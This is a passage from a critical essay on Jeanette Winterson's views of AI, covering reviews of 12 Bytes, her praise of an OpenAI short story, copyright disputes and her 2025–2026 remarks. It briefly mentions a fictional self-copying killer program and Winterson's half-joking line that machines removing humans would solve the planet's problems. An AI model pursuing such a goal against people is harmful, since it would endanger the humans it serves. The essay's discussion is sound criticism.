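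Winterson argues that if women were there from the start, nature can't explain why they are scarce now. Somebody must have left them out, first from the work and then from the histories. "Men invented the geek-gene", she writes, "and then worshipped it as God-given." This history was rather familiar by 2021, as Thomas-Corr noted, but Winterson applies it to AI by treating a data set as a collection of stories. If men wrote most of the stories and put themselves at the centre, a system that learns from them will reproduce them.

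Hiring more women would not be enough to fix that, because a data set is largely a record of what people have already written. This is also a problem for another essay, "Fuck the Binary", in which Winterson suggests that AI could be "a portal into a value-free gender and race experience". A system trained on male-centred stories is hardly value-free. She could answer that she is describing what AI might become, but Victor Stein made the same move from what AI need not do to what it will do.

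### Whose hearts?

Winterson repeatedly argues in the essays that AI is a tool and that everything depends on who uses it and how. She worries that people may transform their biology but remain violent and greedy. If so, she asks, what is the point of opening the garage with a finger and running faster than a cheetah? She wants cooperation to replace competition, and thinks this change has to begin with the stories people tell each other, because they shape what people take to be real. Allington would like to believe this, but points out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, tells powerful stories too.

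Winterson thinks AI "will not be a tool for long; it will be a life-form". In The Irish Times' *I am not afraid of technology. I am afraid of humans* (2023), she said people should therefore use it while they still control it.

Keane's political objections begin with the word "tool". He cites the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that print, radio and television were never neutral because they shaped the people who used them. He also thinks Winterson says too little about who gains and who loses, and nothing about the arms race, although at least 55 governments are developing robots that kill and Israel has used an AI system called Habsora to choose targets in Gaza. Winterson describes how companies manipulate their users but concludes that "the evil is in our hearts", while Keane would place it in corporations and the states that back them.

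Winterson has no good reply on weapons. Her introduction presents war as one of the disasters from which more intelligence might rescue people, but Keane's examples show intelligence, of a sort, making war easier to start and to fight. Since she hopes machines will teach people to cooperate, she needed to address the ones governments were already buying for war.

The charge about inequality is much weaker. In December 2019, a year and a half before *12 Bytes*, Winterson rejected the idea that new technology benefits everyone in time. ArtsJournal's *Jeanette Winterson Is Worried About AI* (2019) quotes her telling *The Guardian* that by then "the rich will control it completely". She thought the world was moving too fast for benefits to trickle down. In the book she says of Amazon, Google and Facebook, "This isn't wealth creation; it is wealth extraction." Keane himself takes from her the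 figure that Meta spends one per cent of its revenue on wages. Two years later she told *The Irish Times* that AI troubled her less than the "small, secretive group of people" in charge of it, and when she says she is afraid of humans, she often means particular people.

Keane is more convincing about remedies, since Winterson offers no list of her own. Stubbings takes from *12 Bytes* the lesson that without fair laws people will repeat the mistakes of the Industrial Revolution. But Keane says Winterson writes that accountability matters and leaves the procedures vague. He suggests some remedies himself, which are open to disagreement, including taxes on automated machines, action against corporate tax evasion and a basic income.

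He is less fair in saying that she would rather dream of leaving the Earth than look after it. She told Cripps that climate change was the biggest threat to everyone, ahead of Brexit and Covid, and she wanted AI mainly to help deal with it.

### Parrots and proofs

Keane also makes claims about what machines can do that were already out of date when he gave the lecture in October 2025. He says AI systems can't think. He follows the linguist Emily Bender, who calls large language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without grasping what they mean. Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI would soon discover new knowledge, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Keane calls both predictions "plain nonsense".

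Five months before the lecture, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a new way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Machines can discover things, and working out a new method or a proof is thinking in any ordinary sense of the word, whatever one believes about consciousness. These results have also made Thomas-Corr's review outdated, since it compared the brainpower of AI to an earthworm's and said that the smartest computers excelled only at a narrow range of tasks.

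One of Keane's technical points has lasted better. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easy to make computers do abstract reasoning but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Keane is right that Winterson never mentions this paradox. She could have used it, because she pictures AGI as a machine that makes cheese on toast while chatting about the garden. Machines can now chat, but making the toast is still difficult for them.

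His political objections don't depend on any of this. If the machines are more capable than he believed, it matters more who owns them.

### Three pints in

Reviewers disagreed most about the book's style. Thomas-Corr found the history lessons patronising, winced at interjections such as "Go girl!" and thought the optimism performative and insincere. Stubbings enjoyed the chatty tone and said it made the essays immediately accessible. Keane described the style as choppy sentences, proverbs and "a bit of swanky swearing", and thought it worked quite often. To Allington, Winterson sounded sometimes like an orderly teacher, sometimes like a preacher and sometimes like a friend telling tall tales in the pub, "three pints in". He never found the prose forbidding, even on Boolean algebra, but he sensed that she had set complications aside.

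Allington likes the book far more than Thomas-Corr does, but both say its optimism comes from choice more than from evidence. Winterson has more or less agreed. When Walsh asked why she was so hopeful, Winterson joked that it was a mental illness, then said she could never have got through her own life otherwise.

According to its publisher, *12 Bytes* was a book of the year in *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and the *Evening Standard*. It also reached people in the field in March 2022, when Winterson discussed it at AI UK, a showcase run by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Sarah Dillon in conversation with Jeanette Winterson* (2022).

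### The forecasts by 2026

Winterson's best prediction was that people would become attached to talking programs, an idea that still sounded eccentric to most people when *12 Bytes* came out. By May 2025 she and Walsh were discussing Zuckerberg's plan to supply AI friends to people who had too few human ones, and companion chatbots are now an ordinary product. She was also right, against Thomas-Corr, to expect AI to become much more general, though she based this on trust in Kurzweil rather than on any argument about how the systems work.

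Her forecast for the metaverse was less accurate. In the book she presents it as a place where people could feel what it is like not to be confined to one physical self, and as "the next step on our evolutionary journey". It has become neither. She had been more cautious on the podcast, where she said it might turn out to be a clunky theme park for making money out of people's desires. In Sydney she said it could still have been an amazing place if Zuckerberg had not controlled it and wanted "to monetise everything". Her forecast failed because of who owned the technology, a problem she had warned about herself.

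Other predictions are harder to judge. She wrote that in the decade from 2020 the internet of things, the network of connected household devices, would "start the forced evolution and gradual dissolution" of *Homo sapiens*. Nobody can say what would count as the start of a gradual dissolution. Her prediction to Cripps about brain implants is more definite. She said that within ten years they were likely to connect people directly to the internet of things, so that "We won't need a device; we will be the device." That period ends in 2031, and halfway through it nearly everyone still needs a device.

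## Articles, interviews and a new book since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sixteen months after *12 Bytes* came out, and Winterson no longer had to persuade readers that AI concerned them. Since then, she has mostly discussed AI in short articles and edited interviews, where she rarely has space to develop an argument. It can also be hard to get a direct answer from her in person. Ash (2023), in *Jeanette Winterson wants more life*, describes interviewing her on stage in Oxford that March. Winterson dismissed the prepared questions, and some of her answers had no discernible connection to what Ash had asked.

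### Agent Smith and the chimps

In October 2023 Factory International opened Aviva Studios, an arts centre in Manchester, with *Free Your Mind*, a stage version of the *Matrix* films. Winterson wrote an essay for the programme, *The Future of Us*. She points out that the programs in the films that cooperate with humans are much more advanced than Agent Smith, a murderous program that endlessly copies itself. She takes this to mean that peaceful cooperation needs a better mind. She then asks how humans can teach machines to give up domination when humans themselves behave like hostile chimps and treat peaceful coexistence as something for losers.

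Winterson writes that "the dystopias we fear are amplifications of our own behaviour". Her evidence is that algorithms used in health care, recruitment, social security and policing produced results as if the world consisted of straight white men. She argues that machines have no bias of their own but get it from their data, a point she had made in *12 Bytes*, and also from the goals that people set. She wants people to ask what the machines' new "thinking" is for, and concludes that working with AI is "our best chance".

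The point about goals is more useful, because a company could clean up its data and still build a system to do something harmful. But if AI amplifies human behaviour, working with it could just as easily amplify the chimp. She answers that people can change first: "We can change the story because we are the story." This leaves most of the work to humans, and it isn't clear what the machine would contribute. She also remarks that removing humans would solve most of the planet's problems, and that nobody should blame the machines if they do it. The remark is half a joke, but also about as close as she comes to the fear that a capable machine might pursue a sensible goal in a disastrous way.

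The next month she was one of twelve writers who discussed AI in *The Guardian*. *‘It is a beast that needs to be tamed’* (Evaristo, Winterson and colleagues, 2023) covered threats and possibilities, and Winterson was hopeful about a posthuman future. In December she told *The Irish Times* that AI was likely to become sentient "in some way", and that people might before long live alongside non-biological life forms that do not die. She gave no reason in the interview for expecting sentience, though *The Stone Gods* had presented Spike's side of the argument.

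The part about Eliot matters more for her later views on AI. Her mother, who thought *Murder in the Cathedral* was a murder mystery, sent her to collect it when she was in her mid-teens. Winterson opened it on the way home, read a line about "sudden painful joy" and burst into tears. She told the newspaper that she gets angry when people call the arts a luxury, since without them "we might as well be machines". In Oxford she had rushed across the stage to show the audience that "we are moved" contains a verb. She judges writing by its effect on the reader, and in 2025 she applied that test to a text written by AI.

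### Mila, Kai and the chatbot

The Southbank Centre in London had commissioned a talk from Winterson on AI and creativity, and its advertisement asked whether AI would ever make great art. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a possible example on X, a story by an unreleased model, along with his prompt for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". In the post, which Zvi reproduces in *They Took MY Job?*, Altman wrote that this was the first time anything written by AI had really struck him, and that it "got the vibe of metafiction so right".

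The narrator is a chatbot that begins by admitting it has instructions. It invents a woman called Mila, who has lost someone called Kai. Mila gives it Kai's texts and emails and asks what he would say about the marigolds, and it searches millions of sentences for a plausible answer. She visits less often and then stops coming. The chatbot decides that its own grief, if it has any, is "not that I feel loss, but that I can never keep it".

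Winterson's story of the widow and the avatar has much the same premise as OpenAI's story, except that the avatar leaves rather than the human. In OpenAI's story the chatbot is also the narrator, a role Winterson had not given to an artificial mind in *Frankissstein*. At least some of this very likely appealed to her.

In *OpenAI's short story is beautiful*, an article for *The Guardian*, Winterson (2025) begins with her preferred name for AI, "alternative intelligence". She finds "artificial", the computer scientist John McCarthy's word from 1956, old-fashioned in a world of ultra-processed food and web-dating. She notes that the physicist Max Tegmark prefers "autonomous". The rest of her case for "alternative" is the same as in *12 Bytes*.

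She gives brief reasons for admiring the story itself. According to Ingram, in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, she accepts that machines cannot feel but says they can be "taught what feeling feels like". She finds the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding" beautiful. The Hoya's *Creative writing model attempts metafictional literature* adds her argument that humans also learn from data. She grants that people will always want to read what other people write, but says they will live among non-biological entities whether they like it or not. She thinks literature lets readers go beyond what they can know first-hand.

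Winterson claims that the story moves a reader by being candid about what a machine lacks, not that the model was sad. Her word "understanding" is more doubtful. The chatbot narrator recalls an update after which it no longer knew that selenium tastes of rubber bands, but there is no reason to think that this happened to the model. The narrator is a character, just as the Jeanette of *Oranges* is. Winterson has spent forty years asking readers not to mistake a narrator for the author, and here she comes close to making that mistake herself.

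### What the other novelists said

*The Guardian* then asked several novelists for their opinions, which The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) quotes at length. Kamila Shamsie, who joined the Centre for New Writing at Manchester in 2017, was the most enthusiastic. She said that if a master's student had handed in the story, she would not have suspected AI and would have been excited about the writer. By the third sentence she had stopped examining the text and was enjoying it. Holloway, the news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, was also moved, and thought of Milan Kundera. These reactions support the first half of Winterson's claim, because at least some experienced readers felt what she felt, though they all knew beforehand that AI had written the story.

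Nick Harkaway made the best objection. He borrowed the phrase "alternative intelligence" but found only an "elegant emptiness", and compared a relationship with such a system to a bird falling in love with its reflection in a window, with an empty room behind the glass. Winterson had already said that machines do not feel, so she can accept the empty room. The reflection is a problem for her because she values AI for being unlike us, and a story assembled from human writing about grief may only reflect us. Her 2023 essay supports Harkaway here, since it described AI as an amplifier of human behaviour.

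Tracy Chevalier blamed the prompt, saying that a request for metafiction was bound to produce "self-referential navel gazing" and was typical of a tech bro. The remark is rude but relevant, because Winterson admires the story for reflecting on itself, which Altman had asked for. He had not asked for a narrator who regrets being unable to grieve, so the model deserves some credit for that, although it is a fairly obvious idea for a story about AI and grief. David Baddiel thought much of the prose was "sound without sense" but called the story "genuinely clever" for using grief to undercut its own pretensions to humanity. His view is close to Winterson's, though he liked the sentences less.

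The most thorough reply is Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, in which the novelist Lincoln Michel reads the story as he would a student's. He thinks the premise is fine and even likes the selenium passage. But he finds that the idea never develops, Mila is barely a character, and the metaphors are mixed. One passage goes from nails and scaffolding to a spell, then to cut, dyed and draped cloth. The twist, that there was a prompt, repeats what the first line already said. Michel doubts that the story would get past the first readers at a decent magazine.

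Michel also complains that Winterson hardly discusses the story. She gives it one paragraph and quotes a sentence about mourning, oceans and the colour blue without explaining what is good about it. He suspects that she loves "the idea of loving an AI story". He is right that the article is mostly about AI, and it offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that the story is beautiful. His other argument, that a model has no experiences or intentions and so cannot choose details for a purpose, is weaker as a reply to her. Even if that is true, the story might still move a reader, which is all that Winterson's test requires.

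*OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025), a column in The Irish Times, argued that both camps had missed the point. It said that judging the story as if it had appeared in *The Stinging Fly*, an Irish literary magazine, was a mistake, because AI-generated stories demand a new kind of literacy. Winterson would probably agree, but neither she nor Altman asked for the story to be judged by a different standard. They praised it as writing, and Michel answered them on those terms.

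### "Pay artists"

The same *Guardian* article includes Winterson's clearest statement on copyright. She thinks writers and artists are right to make a fuss about companies training AI on their work without permission. "Pay artists," she writes. "It really is that simple." She argues that technology companies pay for lawyers and lobbyists, so they can pay for this work too.

Many other novelists share her grievance. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59 per cent of the published novelists surveyed said they knew that companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment. Thirty-nine per cent said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 51 per cent thought it likely to replace their work entirely. Besides payment, the novelists wanted informed consent and openness from the companies, which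 payment alone would not provide. A fee would not satisfy a novelist who does not want AI trained on her books, so the issue is less simple than Winterson suggests.

Ingram and Winterson both liked the story but disagree about payment. Ingram, who thought it was pretty good, thinks that training on published work should count as fair use, as Google's book scanning did, though he admits this opinion is very unpopular. Winterson shares the politics of Harkaway, who disliked the story and wanted the British government to protect individual artists against software companies. Her views are consistent with *12 Bytes*, where she welcomed the technology but distrusted its owners.

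### One Aladdin Two Lamps

Winterson told Ash in 2023 that she was planning another story of her life, built around Aladdin, for the fortieth anniversary of *Oranges*. The book, *One Aladdin Two Lamps*, came out in November 2025. It combines memoir and essay with a retelling of the *One Thousand and One Nights*, in which Shahrazad puts off her execution by telling the king a story every night. Winterson casts herself as Aladdin, the poor boy whose life changes, and says reading showed her that she could change her own.

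The Broad, an online magazine, reads the book as a defence of imagination and storytelling in the age of AI, and calls it a "bold frenzy" of connected narratives. Its reviewer, who is not religious, says the launch, held in a church on a stormy evening, was perhaps the closest she had come to a religious experience. Readers who found Winterson too preachy in *12 Bytes* may be put off by this. The Barcelona arts centre CCCB presented the Spanish and Catalan editions in 2026. Barcelona Metropolitan describes her work as a defence of imagination as a way to resist convention.

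In the *Matrix* essay, Winterson said that people can change the story because they are the story. In *One Aladdin Two Lamps* she applies this idea to a single life, and she repeated it in Shanghai in August 2026, when a reader asked how to recover from a bad childhood. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, she said that people can change the past by understanding it differently. The idea works much better for a life than for an industry. Winterson can reinterpret her Accrington childhood without anyone's permission, but changing a company's training data or business plan would take the laws and payments she calls for elsewhere.

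### A prize and a plate of sausages

Readers of the Mila story in 2025 knew that an AI had written it, but the next dispute was about a story published under a person's name. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation announced the regional winners of its Short Story Prize, and *Granta* published the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers soon alleged that an AI had written it, and Defector's *The Written Word Is Having A Rough Week* said this seemed to be true. Sigrid Rausing, the publisher of *Granta*, noted the irony that AI is the most efficient tool for detecting AI. The Trinidadian novelist Kevin Jared Hosein replied, "You have human eyes," according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Hosein was judging a Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival contest that banned entrants from using language models even to edit or summarise.

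A contributor to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) was calmer, and said literature might become more popular as machines took over other work, much as chess survived computers. The same writer thought the disputed story was not very good. A contributor to Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the age of AI* called AI a mirror that can only repeat what people already know, and wanted creative writing to be the last stand against replacement.

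Winterson's praise of the Mila story offers little support to anyone who passes off a machine's work as their own, because the effect she admired depends on readers knowing that a machine wrote it. They may be touched by a machine describing what it cannot feel, but if they believed a person had written the same lines, they would be reading a person pretending to be a machine. Shamsie's remark about the master's student is more worrying for prize judges, since she thought the story would have worked on her even if she hadn't known a machine wrote it.

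Joanne Harris, who wrote *Chocolat*, takes the opposite side from Winterson. In *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI*, she argues that art is how people share their lives with each other. She says technology companies take artists' work, often without consent, and turn it into "AI slop", which she compares to sausages made from the worst parts of the animal. She rejects supporters' comparison of AI to the printing press, because the press spread human work more widely, while AI takes work away from the people who made it. Publishers already use AI for jobs that used to go to illustrators, translators and audiobook narrators. The average professional author earns less than £7,000 a year, so she fears that soon only the privileged will be able to stay in the business.

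Harris's strongest argument is about jobs, which Winterson has discussed much less. Paying novelists for training data doesn't help translators who have lost work. Her claim that AI has no intelligence, only prediction, is weaker, for the reasons given earlier against Keane. But she expects the writing to improve, and says that even better work would still be "just a simulation of life". She sees a story as a message from somebody, which loses its purpose without a sender. Winterson disagrees, and says she was moved even though she accepts that the feeling is simulated.

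### An AI girlfriend in Shanghai

Winterson sounded more like Harris in August 2026, when she was a guest at the Shanghai International Literary Week. At an event on the 12th, her translator Yu Shi wondered whether people might be lucky if an AI learned about love from Winterson's books. Winterson replied that an AI company had already put them on its servers and paid her very well. She said she might spend the money on an AI girlfriend. Zhu, who reported the exchange in Chinese, doesn't name the company or give the sum. It is also unclear whether the company asked her first, but it did pay her, as she had demanded in *The Guardian*.

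She then told a story about her friend, the composer Max Richter, whom DeepMind had invited to play Beethoven. She thought the company wanted to know how hard it is to write very complex music, and treated composing as a problem to solve faster. She said that people love the process. She told young writers worried about competition that AI keeps copying the things we call books and is interested in a product, while humans are interested in one another and in how the thing gets made, and that nothing can stop people from writing.

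This may be less of a retreat from her March 2025 article than it looks. A machine that only copies books is hardly an alternative intelligence, and "copying" is a poor description of systems that have found new mathematics. But Winterson was encouraging an anxious audience, and her words were translated by an interpreter and then reported, so the exact verb should not be given too much weight. Her point about process is also compatible with the article, which she wrote as a reader. A reader can enjoy a story without caring how long it took to write, even if a writer who has a machine produce it misses the part Winterson thinks worth having.

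Most of what she said about the arts in Shanghai was also in the *Irish Times* interview. She told the audience that if music and stories are a luxury, then so is being human. She still wants companies to pay, still distrusts the people who run them and still expects imagination to get humanity out of trouble. The main change is in emphasis, from what machines might add to what people should refuse to give up. That is understandable after three years in which machines learned to write and her audiences started to worry about their jobs.

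Winterson has not yet explained how a machine that copies can also be an alternative intelligence. She writes a Substack newsletter, *Mind Over Matter*. She told the Shanghai audience that she was working on a small book about writing, though she thinks there are already many terrible books on the subject.
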